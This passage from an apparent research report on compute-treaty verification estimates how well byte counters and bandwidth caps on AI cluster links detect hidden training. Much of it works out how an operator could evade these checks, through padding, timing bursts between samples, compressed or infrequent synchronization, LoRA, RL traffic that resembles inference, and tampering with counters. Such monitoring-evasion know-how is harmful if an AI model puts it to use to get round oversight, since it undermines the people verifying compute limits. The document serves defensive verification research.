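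For the law to hold, the noise must follow a bell curve and be independent from one use of the channel to the next. The sender and receiver must also share a long enough secret, and the sender must know a minimum level for the watcher's noise. Without that minimum, the safe amount grows somewhat more slowly than √*n*.

*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) covers a case closer to a byte counter. The sender slips extra packets into somebody else's stream, and the watcher can't see the contents. The honest packets arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate the watcher knows. If the extra packets also arrive at random, the watcher's best test needs only the total count, not the exact timings.

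For a stream of a million honest packets a day, the formula implies that a sender could add about 140 packets in one day while the watcher's false-alarm and missed-detection rates still added up to at least 90%, compared with 100% for pure guessing. Over 100 days, the number of packets the sender could add under the same condition grows only tenfold, to about 1,400, or 14 a day.

This is only an analogy for a cluster, where the inspector doesn't know the honest rate in advance. According to *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016), earlier work found that the square-root law no longer limits the sender when the watcher is unsure of the noise level, so the sender can keep up a constant hidden rate. The paper argues that this result exaggerates the sender's advantage because it always assumes the noise level that is worst for the watcher.

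An operator who influences the baseline creates the same kind of uncertainty. If the inspector knows a rack's honest average of 1.44 MB/s only to within 5%, no window is long enough to reveal an excess of 72 kB/s. A fixed limit well above normal traffic has the same effect, because the operator can send extra traffic up to the limit in every window. In both cases, the hidden bytes can grow in proportion to time instead of its square root.

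### Why demand does not average out

The windows of real traffic are not independent either. In *On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic*, Leland and Willinger analysed hundreds of millions of packets recorded on office networks between 1989 and 1992. They found bursts at every time scale from milliseconds to hours, so averaging over longer periods smoothed the traffic much less than standard models predicted. In their model, the variance of an average over *n* windows falls as 1/*n*^*β*, with *β* between 0 and 1, instead of as 1/*n*. If *β* were 0.5, the excess in the earlier example would take 810,000 one-minute windows, or about a year and a half, to reach three standard deviations, instead of 15 hours.

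Requests to AI models behave similarly. *DualScale* (Basit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a week of requests to Microsoft's Azure service. The variance of the request rate, divided by its mean, fell only from 1.4 over 0.1-second windows to about 0.7 over windows of 1,000 to 10,000 seconds. If the requests had been independent, the variance would have fallen 100,000-fold between the 0.1-second and 10,000-second windows. *ServeGen* (2025), which covers billions of requests over four months, found bursts too complex for any single random process to describe.

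Part of this variation is a daily cycle, which an inspector can predict. *WarmServe* (2025) describes a method that forecasts a model's peak load from previous days and recent windows, with an average accuracy of 92.7%. Subtracting such a forecast would remove much of this cycle. However, a forecast based on the operator's own history would include any steady hidden excess, so it can't replace a baseline recorded under supervision.

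That baseline also goes out of date. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.1 billion requests to one platform over twelve months in *A Year in LLM Serving*. Daily requests rose until late summer and autumn and then declined. Prompts grew longer and answers shorter, and the number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before falling back. An inspector who measured normal traffic in the first month would have had the wrong baseline for much of the year.

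Even so, this drift is small compared with ordinary training. The platform's 38 trillion tokens would take up about 77 TB at 2 bytes each. A training run averaging 1 GB/s, as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, transfers more than that in a day.

### The alarms in the 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared graphs of training and inference and chose limits between the two, without modeling the noise. One alarm goes off when traffic between servers exceeds 1 MB/s, and the other when it exceeds 2 GB in an hour. The hourly limit is stricter for steady traffic, because 1 MB/s sustained for an hour is 3.6 GB. A constant 0.7 MB/s would trigger only the hourly alarm. Their text service used about 10 kB/s, or 36 MB an hour, well below both limits.

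The prototype reads its counters every 15 seconds, while gradient exchanges finish in milliseconds. The rate alarm checks only at the end of each 15-second period, so an operator could time transfers to fall between checks and never trigger it. The hourly alarm would still count those bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore trust volume more than momentary rates, which they also found noisy. They think millisecond precision would take considerable work and could make the system much more expensive to adopt.

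The alarms also caught low-communication training, in which the servers synchronized only once every 500 steps. Each synchronization used up the hourly allowance in 10 to 13 seconds. At 2 bytes per weight, one synchronization of the 8-billion-weight model moves 16 GB, or eight times the hourly allowance. Synchronizing less often would therefore not have avoided the alarm, unless each synchronization was spread over at least eight hours.

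These limits suit that small cluster but would be too low for a larger one. A 72-GPU rack sending 1.44 MB/s of answers would trigger both alarms even if it did no training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend fitting the limits to the number of requests and the size of the outputs. They admit that they chose theirs partly by eye, and that measuring every kind of workload for long enough would take a lot of work.

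### Loading a model sets off the alarm

Honest operators would trigger the alarm whenever they loaded a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest avoiding this by looking at traffic over a longer period, allowing exceptions for infrequent bursts, or having the operator send the weights through a server that the inspector trusts to check them first.

A longer period works only for small models, because loading DeepSeek-R1 once would use up 28 days of the hourly allowance. An exception for infrequent bursts would be risky because low-communication training also produces infrequent bursts of about the same size. The inspector could limit the exception to incoming data, since synchronization also sends data out. The trusted server gives the strongest check, but somebody has to build it and both sides have to accept it.

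### Who controls the counter

These limits mean little if the operator can change the readings. The prototype's monitoring program runs on the operator's machines, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an average developer could hide violations without much effort. Their proposed procedure requires the operator to vouch that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. The operator could promise this, or security hardware could certify it cryptographically. The prototype covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server, leaving out other routes such as management networks.

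Counters built into the chips have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold against an operator who owns the hardware only if the chips prevent that operator from disabling, altering or faking the readings. Software alone can't guarantee any of these protections.

The inspector could instead measure from outside the operator's machines. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector owns the power meter and that any tampering would be visible. For network links, nacicankaya estimates that optical taps inside the data center would cost 0.2 to 1.5% of the data center's price. A device that only counts bytes should be simpler than a tap that processes the data. The operator could still route traffic around the device, interfere with its reports or sabotage it before installation.

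The operator also has to trust the device not to leak secrets. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build its own device and install the two in series on the same link. For a device that reports on a data center's external link, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes using passive optical splitters to give the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector.

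### An alarm compared with a cap

An alarm lets excess traffic through for the inspector to investigate afterwards, and the operator could then argue that it came from loading a model or from a busy day. A bandwidth cap avoids that dispute by slowing or blocking any traffic above the limit. It also avoids the sampling problem, because the device that carries the traffic enforces the limit directly.

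The two also differ in what padding costs. An operator with idle links can add dummy traffic almost for free if nobody objects to the total. Under a cap of *C* bytes per window, real inference traffic *S*, training traffic *R* and padding *P* have to share the same allowance:

*R* ≤ *C* − *S* − *P*.

Each byte of padding takes the place of a byte the operator could have used for training, so a cheating operator would do best to send no padding and use all the capacity left over from inference to send gradients.

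But a cap doesn't show whether anyone is training. The operator can use the spare capacity in every window throughout the run, so the cap's protection depends on how much it slows training. An inspector could add an alarm below the cap to look for a persistent excess, but padding would then become useful again, because an operator who always sent just under the cap would show the same constant volume whether or not it was training.

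### Where a limit of 1 Gbps per pod comes from

Lucid Computing derived its proposed cap from what the hardware can do instead of from recorded traffic. The 6-trillion-weight model in its estimate uses about 400 billion weights for each token, so reading one token takes about 800 billion arithmetic operations. At half its peak speed, the 72-GPU rack performs 360 quadrillion operations per second, so it can read at most

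360 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (800 × 10⁹) = 450,000 tokens per second.

Memory speed limits how fast the rack can write answers. Lucid estimates that the rack can run the model about 90 times per second for more than 1,000 users at once, or roughly 100,000 tokens per second. Lucid uses these speeds to estimate traffic of a few megabytes per second for text and up to 60 MB/s for reading images. Returning embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, would take about 10 MB/s.

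Lucid took the largest of these figures, roughly doubled it and proposed a limit of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. A pod can therefore send up to 7.5 GB in any minute, in one burst or a steady stream. Because the calculation starts from the chips' speed, an operator can't raise the limit by padding traffic while the inspector measures a baseline. The operator can still influence the limit through the model it declares, because a rack can read more text with a model that needs less computation per token.

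### How tight a cap can be

A text service would use only about 5% of Lucid's cap, and an operator could use the rest for training. With the same twofold margin, a text-only pod would need a cap of about 12 MB/s. In Lucid's model, the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap ten times tighter makes training ten times slower. But under the 12 MB/s cap, a pod that read mostly images would run at a fifth to two fifths of its normal speed. Scher and Thiergart also warn that strict limits could allow text while ruling out images and video.

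A tight cap would also delay model loading, because Lucid's calculation includes only prompts and answers. At 125 MB/s, a pod would need about 3 hours to receive DeepSeek-R1 and 13 hours to receive a 6-trillion-weight model at 1 byte per weight. At the prototype's 1 MB/s, loading DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks. Operators who change models often would need an exception or a trusted loading server.

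Lucid's limit would rule out serving designs that run prefill and decode in separate pods. A single eight-GPU prefill server running MiniMax-M2.5 produces 7.5 GB/s of cache, 60 times the limit for an entire 72-GPU pod.

Lucid also wants a router to send each request to a random pod, which would make it hard for pods to cooperate on training. Each request would then have to carry the user's whole conversation, and Lucid expects the routing to reduce performance, especially under heavy load. To ease the load, a pod could signal the router for a break of about ten seconds, as long as only a few pods did so at once. A model's web searches and programs would also have to run outside the pod, and the results would come back as new requests. Lucid thinks ordinary text services could adapt fairly easily, but that interactive debugging, direct database access and experimental research code would suffer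 much more.

An inspector could set a different cap for each declared service, such as a lower cap for text pods than for image pods. But an operator would then need permission to move a pod from one service to another, and the models in use on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied changed throughout the year.

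## How much training scale must a cheater give up to fit under the total?

An operator who wants to train under an inspector's limit can send less data or take longer. Over a whole run, one pod has to send

*R* = *B* × *K* ÷ *H* bytes,

where *B* is the size of one synchronization, *K* is the number of training steps and *H* is the number of steps between synchronizations. Under a cap of *C* bytes per second, this takes at least *R* ÷ *C* seconds. Halving the cap doubles the time, so a patient operator can still send everything eventually.

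A cheater who synchronized at every step, as in ordinary training, would need decades or longer to send the traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at about 235,000 steps. A pod that sent a 1.342 TB gradient at every step would send 315 petabytes. That would take 80 years at Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s), and about 10,000 years at the 1 MB/s limit in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. If the pod synchronized only once every 500 steps, the total would fall to 631 TB, which would take 58 days at Lucid's cap and 20 years at the prototype's limit.

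### How training works with few synchronizations

Low-communication training makes *H* large. In DiLoCo, which a Google DeepMind group introduced in 2023, several groups of chips start from the same weights, and each trains alone on its own data for *H* steps. Each group then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights to get an outer gradient, which summarizes what the group learned in those steps. The groups average their outer gradients, use the average to update the shared weights, and start again from the updated weights. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the result is much better if each update also builds on the direction of previous updates than if the groups simply average their weights.

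An outer gradient has one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient, so DiLoCo cuts the total traffic by a factor of *H* but leaves each burst as large as before. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different steps while the chips keep computing. This lowers the peaks an inspector might look for but does not change the total traffic.

Operators can also send less data in each synchronization. They can round each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32, or send only the largest numbers and add the rest to the next update. These reductions multiply with those from synchronizing less often.

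Groups that train separately use computing power less efficiently, because their weights drift in different directions between synchronizations and the average of their updates is less useful than a single update computed together. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 steps between synchronizations at a small loss of quality. However, going from one group to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6, though nobody has tested anything close to that many.

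### The 2026 test on Llama 3.1 8B

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, synchronizing once every 500 steps cut traffic between the two servers from over 10 TB in an ordinary run to about 100 GB, but the remaining short bursts still triggered the alarm.

To avoid the alarm, the operator would have to spread the traffic out. At the prototype's limit of 2 GB an hour, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months, and the low-communication run's 100 GB would take 50 hours. The ordinary run moved its 10 TB in about an hour and a half, at about 2 GB/s, so the low-communication run would take roughly 35 times as long under the limit as the ordinary run took without one.

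For a model this small, 50 hours is not much of a deterrent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that an operator can make up for a low limit by training for longer, but they don't consider this a major concern because a reasonable limit would make training prohibitively slow, such as 100 times slower. Whether the slowdown would be that large depends on the cap, the size of the model and how far the operator can compress the updates.

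### One synchronization of a 671-billion-weight model

DeepSeek-R1 is a better example of a model that an agreement might cover. One full synchronization takes as long as loading the model, or about 3 hours at Lucid's cap. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the 500 steps between synchronizations take 1.4 hours. If the chips keep computing while the data travels, the slowdown factor is

*B* ÷ (*C* × *H* × *t*),

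where *t* is the time per step. A result below 1 means that the cap doesn't slow the run at all.

The table applies this to three caps mentioned earlier: the prototype's, a tight cap for pods that serve only text, and Lucid's. The last column gives the largest model that could train at full speed under each cap, again assuming 500 steps of 10 seconds each.

| Cap per pod | One synchronization at 16 bits per weight | Slowdown | One synchronization at 4 bits per weight | Slowdown | Largest model with no slowdown, at 4 bits |
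|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | 270 times | 3.9 days | 67 times | 10 billion weights |
| 12 MB/s | 31 hours | 22 times | 7.8 hours | 5.6 times | 120 billion weights |
| 125 MB/s | 3 hours | 2.1 times | 45 minutes | None | 1.25 trillion weights |

The step time is a guess, and the slowdowns are inversely proportional to it. DeepSeek trained for about two months, or around 22 seconds per step. With steps that long, even the 16-bit update would just fit under Lucid's cap. Synchronizing less often than every 500 steps would also help the operator, but it would reduce quality somewhat further.

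A cheater gives up more scale than the last column shows. Developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so computation grows with the square of the model's size. At full speed, a cheater could train a 1.25-trillion-weight model under Lucid's cap but only a 10-billion-weight model under the prototype's. The smaller model has 125 times fewer weights, so training it would take about 16,000 times less computation.

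### Does Lucid's cap stop models that fit in one pod?

Lucid Computing designed its cap to prevent the training of models larger than today's largest, and doesn't claim to detect training inside a single pod. It does say that the cap and the random routing of requests would deny smaller models "any efficient multi-pod scale-out". But by the arithmetic above, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 could train across many pods with 4-bit updates without the cap slowing it.

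The random routing would not help much either. It hinders delivery to a particular pod, which matters when only a few pods can use a message. But when every training pod has a full copy of the model, they all need the same averaged update, so a pod can use any copy that reaches it. Some deliveries would be repeats, but that waste is small compared with the penalty that Lucid calculates for larger models.

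For a sense of scale, Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest training run ever conducted in the open, with pretraining due to finish on December 1. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 racks of 72 GPUs for about three months and performs 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in total.

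At Lucid's figure of 8 bytes of working data per weight, training this model takes 4.3 TB of memory, about a third of a rack's fast memory, so each rack could hold its own copy. Sending a 4-bit update would take 36 minutes under Lucid's cap, so the racks could synchronize about 3,600 times in three months. Epoch AI's trend implies that dividing the work among 11 racks would make the run about 1.6 times as long, or about five months instead of three.

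That is a small sacrifice for a government that wants the model. An alarm set below the cap would give the inspector a better chance of detecting the training. For the DeepSeek-sized model, 4-bit updates would average about 67 MB/s in each direction, more than ten times what Lucid expects from a busy text service.

### Lucid's model for a run ten times the frontier

The penalty is much higher for a model that one pod can't hold. Lucid considers a model with 60 trillion weights, which it takes to be ten times the size of current frontier models. Training this model would require about 480 TB of memory, while a rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, or 30.5 TB including the slower memory attached to its processors. The operator would have to split the model into stages of consecutive layers and put each stage in a different pod. Low-communication training can't remove the traffic between stages,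 because the intermediate results for every token have to pass through every stage.

Lucid estimates the slowdown factor, *I*, as

*I* ≥ *τ*₀ × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* ÷ (*f* × *β*).

- *τ*₀ is the number of tokens per second that one pod could process in training without a cap. Lucid uses 12,000.
- *S* is the number of stages. Using both kinds of memory, the model needs at least 16. Each token crosses the *S* − 1 boundaries between stages once on the way forward and once on the way back, which gives 2(*S* − 1) crossings.
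- *b* is the number of bytes per crossing. With 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, it is about 33,000.
- *f* is the share of pods that can use a given message. Each pod can hold a sixteenth of the model, so a randomly routed message reaches a pod with the right stage about one time in 16.
- *β* is the cap, 125 million bytes per second.

This gives

12,000 × 30 × 32,768 ÷ (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 1,500.

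If the operator can compress the intermediate results fourfold without harming the model, the factor falls to about 370. If the model has to fit in fast memory alone, it needs 36 stages, and the factor rises to nearly 8,000, or about 2,000 with the same compression.

Lucid's reference run needs 10²⁷ operations, which would take one unrestricted pod 110 years. If the run needed 370 times as much pod time, it would take 10,000 pods about four years. Lucid values the diverted computing time at $50 to 100 billion.

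Nobody has built or attacked this design yet, and Lucid gives inconsistent figures for the minimum penalty. Its main text claims at least 350 times, but its appendix allows for 140 if two unproven techniques both work, and the appendix's summary claims only 100. The assumptions behind these figures matter more than the differences between them, and two of those assumptions look fragile.

The factor depends partly on random routing. Without it, *f* would be 1 and the factor would be about 90 instead of 1,500. Lucid calculates that an operator who could choose which pods sit behind which router would face a factor as low as 25 with compression. It therefore recommends that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

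The other is the limit on compression. Lucid assumes the cheater can compress intermediate results fourfold to eightfold, but Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 2026 run by the company Macrocosmos that used 64-fold compression. Putting 64 into Lucid's formula reduces the slowdown from 1,500-fold to about 24-fold, even with random routing. This evidence is weak for now, because the company stopped the run to save money after only 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to show how good a finished model would be. Epoch AI also mentions a method from Pluralis Research that compressed intermediate results up to 100-fold while training a model with 8 billion weights. Lucid lists better compression as a risk to watch.

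The penalty is also smaller for smaller models. For a model twice the size of the frontier, with 12 trillion weights and the same *b*, the formula gives a penalty of about 300, or 75 with fourfold compression. A model that fits in a single stage has no crossings, so the formula puts no limit on the run, and only the synchronization traffic between copies limits it. By Lucid's memory figures, this applies to models of up to about 3.8 trillion weights, although the pod can serve a model of 6 trillion.

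### The largest low-communication runs so far

Several groups have trained language models over ordinary internet links, mostly to let volunteers and small companies pool their chips. Their results are the best evidence of what low-communication training can do at scale. The compute figures for Consilience and Orion-100B are estimates from the usual formula of six operations per weight per token.

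| Run | Published | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | About 10 GB per update, every 100 steps |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | A compressed update at every step |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2 GB sent per participant, every 30 steps |
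| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 MB per transfer between stages, and weights every 10 steps |

INTELLECT-1, by the company Prime Intellect, used up to 14 groups of eight GPUs. Each group computed for about 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes synchronizing. Nous Research, which developed Consilience, called it the largest distributed pre-training run ever by both model and dataset size in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is about what guessing would give.

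Covenant-72B was the first of these runs to match a well-known model of similar size. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight GPUs, trained it over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored slightly lower than Llama 2 70B on most of the other tests.

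Much of the saving came from compression. A participant sent only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096 in an outer gradient, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This comes to about 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits. The participant kept what it had left out and added most of it to the next update.

These settings imply that each participant sent about 11 TB over the whole run, in roughly 5,500 rounds. Without compression, and synchronizing at every step, each would have sent about 24,000 TB at 16 bits per weight. Each participant also had to download everyone else's updates, about 175 TB in total. At Lucid's cap, those downloads would take 16 days, compared with at least 80 days for the whole run. Under the prototype's limit of 2 GB an hour, the uploads alone would take more than seven months.

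This method becomes less attractive as the number of pods grows, because each pod has to download more. For a DeepSeek-sized model on 20 pods, each pod would send 18 GB per synchronization but receive about 350 GB from the others. That is slightly more than it would receive if a server averaged the updates and sent the result back at 4 bits per weight. An inspector who counts traffic in each direction would therefore learn more from the incoming bytes.

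The published timings don't quite fit these volumes. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per 20-minute round, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. Receiving 38 GB at that speed would take about ten minutes, so the links were probably faster than stated or some of the transfer happened during the computation.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used its own hardware to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization over the same distances. In simulations with eight data centers, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. That is slightly less than Lucid's cap, although a data center holds far more chips than a pod. In real experiments,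 average test scores were 64.4% with ordinary training and 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo.

Other claims of scale are based on much less training. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a 2026 demonstration of decentralized training with a 176-billion-weight model on four machines connected over the internet. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans for a far larger run on the network that had produced Covenant-72B. By August, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, a 70-day competition on that network had produced a model with 10 billion weights.

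### What a simulator predicts for larger runs

These runs are all far smaller than the ones an agreement would aim to prevent. To estimate what happens at larger scales, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator from the results of published experiments. The simulated cheater has no declared cluster, hides many small groups of chips at separate sites, and has about two years to finish training. Each group has an ordinary internet connection and at most the computing power of 16 H100 GPUs.

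The simulator multiplies the raw computation by an efficiency factor that accounts for several losses. The steps between synchronizations typically waste 2 to 10% of the computation, compression wastes about 1%, and drift between groups can waste anywhere from 10 to 85%. Rahman then applies a second discount, because small groups of chips have little memory and so have to train a smaller model on more text than is ideal.

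Hardware cost rises much faster than training scale. Reaching 10²⁵ operations after the efficiency loss takes 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, while reaching 10²⁶ takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The larger run costs more than 120 times as much for ten times the computation, and after the second discount it is worth only about three times as much as the smaller one.

Bandwidth matters too, as these estimates for 10²⁵ operations show.

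| Bandwidth per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbps | 16 | $13 million |

Rahman estimates that training at 100 Mbps costs about three times as much as in one ordinary cluster. Lucid's cap gives each GPU about 14 Mbps, or about 220 Mbps for a 16-chip site, which falls between the 100 and 300 Mbps rows. By that comparison, the cap would raise the cost two- or threefold, in line with the modest slowdowns calculated above. The cost rises sharply only below 30 Mbps per site, which is much closer to the prototype's limit than to Lucid's.

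Rahman considers bandwidth caps impractical because nobody could police every home and office internet connection. That objection doesn't apply to a declared cluster, where the inspector can control the links. But a 72-GPU rack in such a cluster has six to ten times as much fast memory as one of Rahman's 16-chip groups, so a cheating operator could fit a larger model in it and lose less to the second discount.

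An inspector could therefore limit memory too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, changed its proposed treaty to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*.

The simulator's predictions for the largest runs are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 groups, then extrapolated them up to 300-fold in model size and 250-fold in the number of groups. He thinks most of these extrapolations underestimate what a cheater could do. Covenant-72B supports this, since its compression was nearly ten times better than the value originally used in the simulator. On the other hand, he assumes that the cheater has enough text to train on and can keep the operation secret for two years.

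### How far low-communication runs trail the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

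Covenant-72B narrowed the gap somewhat. It used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/140 of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 and about a sixth of Marin's run on 11 racks. It was eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, released about 15 months earlier, which implies growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of the rapid catching up that Epoch AI's longer series suggests.

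The lag in quality is two or three years. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed old-fashioned by 2026.

This lag comes mainly from the volunteers' lack of chips. In December 2025, the network training Covenant-72B had about 1/300 of the effective computing power of the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI thinks such networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on the largest volunteer computing project and the hardware behind Bitcoin. Very little of the lag comes from slow links, and Epoch AI expects compression and less frequent synchronization to keep bandwidth from limiting such runs any time soon.

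A cheating operator already has the chips, so the small size of the public runs is weak evidence of what it could train. Large companies have reasons of their own to develop these methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites to get around local limits on electricity supply, and Google DeepMind developed Decoupled DiLoCo partly to keep training going when chips fail.

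## Which kinds of training does the volume test miss?

A byte counter on a pod's uplink detects training by the large gradients that pods send one another. Some training sends no gradients between pods, and some sends so few that the total resembles a text service's. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as a drawback of their method, saying that the traffic gap holds mainly for pretraining that updates all of a model's weights and that the method may not work against other kinds of training. Lucid Computing's cap is also not meant to stop training a model that fits in one pod, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning inside one pod.

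### Training inside one pod

If a model and its working data fit in one pod, the gradients never reach the uplink. A 72-GPU rack has enough memory to train a model of almost 4 trillion weights, so computing speed limits it long before memory does. Lucid assumes a rack in training reaches 40% of its peak speed, which gives about 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year. Marin's run on 11 racks implies only about 10²⁴ per rack per year, so Lucid's figure is probably optimistic. The table shows how long one rack would need at each speed.

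| Training run | Operations | At Lucid's speed | At the speed of Marin's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 19 days | 6 months |
| Marin's 535-billion-weight model | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 months | 33 months |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 11 years | 100 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 55 years | 500 years |

The threshold comes from a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

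While the model trains, little crosses the uplink except its training text. Covenant-72B's text, about 2.2 TB, would arrive at 1.3 MB/s over 19 days, slightly less than the 1.8 MB/s of prompts that Lucid expects a busy rack to receive. The rack would send out almost nothing, which is unusual for a service, but padding with 1 or 2 MB/s of dummy answers would hide this. When training ends, the 144 GB of finished weights have to leave the pod unless the operator serves the model from there, but an honest rack sends that much in answers in about 28 hours.

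This gap would matter little if the agreement banned only runs above 10²⁶ operations, because a single rack could not perform that many operations in any useful time. But byte counts on the uplink could not verify a ban on all new training.

### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. One method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, for example 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. These hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the gradient is 128 times smaller.

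That reduction alone would not hide a large run spread over many pods. If the same ratio applied to DeepSeek-R1, each gradient would be about 10.5 GB. Sending one every 10 seconds would take 1 GB/s, eight times Lucid's cap and hundreds of times the traffic of a text service. LoRA produces little traffic between pods when the work fits in one pod or when the pods also synchronize rarely. With 500 steps between synchronizations, the average falls to about 2 MB/s, which is close to what a rack sends when answering users.

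The alarms in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype would also have been less likely to detect LoRA training. A full synchronization of their model used eight times the hourly allowance, but a LoRA update 128 times smaller would use only a sixteenth of it. The rate alarm might still catch the burst, but only if a check happened during it.

An honest service can also move small sets of added weights. Lucid lists many uses of LoRA during inference among the workloads its design could accommodate fairly easily, so an inspector could not treat every such transfer as a sign of training.

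LoRA limits what a cheater can achieve, because it can change the model only in restricted ways and needs a capable model to start from. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend studying whether a version of LoRA could also work for pretraining. If it could, the gap in the volume test would be much more serious.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, such as math or programming problems. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Because each update changes the model, it has to produce new attempts after every one. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, which spends most of its computation learning from fixed data.

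In reinforcement learning (RL), generating the attempts is inference, and it usually takes most of the time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed 20 steps on a model with 7 billion weights and found that generation took 58 to 71% of each step. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. In the main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% of the time for a model with 8 billion weights and 87% for one with 30 billion. In a short first stage, when answers were shorter, it took 37% and 23%. The main stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, or about a day on a 72-GPU rack.

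Developers usually generate the attempts on some machines and train the model on others. If the two groups are in different pods, the attempts travel to the training pod and updated weights travel back. Gradients cross the uplink only if several pods share the training.

RL attempts look like a normal service because they consist of tokens. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trained its model with the same software and tools that its customers use, because a model learns best in the conditions it will later work in (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The coding environments ran on separate machines, as Lucid's design would also require of an honest service. A developer therefore has good reason to make RL sessions resemble real use, even when there is no inspector to deceive.

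Sending the full weights back after every step would be conspicuous. The model Cursor trained has 1.04 trillion weights, and at 1 byte per weight, one copy would take 2.3 hours to pass through Lucid's cap. But each RL step changes the weights very little. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied five models with up to 7 billion weights. In a typical step, about 99% of the weights did not change when rounded to the 16 bits the chips compute with. For the largest model, the data to send shrank from 14 GB to 140 MB.

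Cursor reports sending updates of a few gigabytes per step to clusters in the United States and Europe. If each update is 5 GB and a step takes 15 minutes as in the larger CantoneseLLM run, each generating pod would receive an average of 5.6 MB/s. Lucid expects a busy text pod to receive about as much in prompts.

A run can become quite large before gradients have to cross an uplink. In the larger CantoneseLLM run, generation took 770 seconds of an 889-second step. At that ratio, one training pod could process the output of about six generating pods, so a hidden run could use around 500 GPUs without exchanging any gradients between pods.

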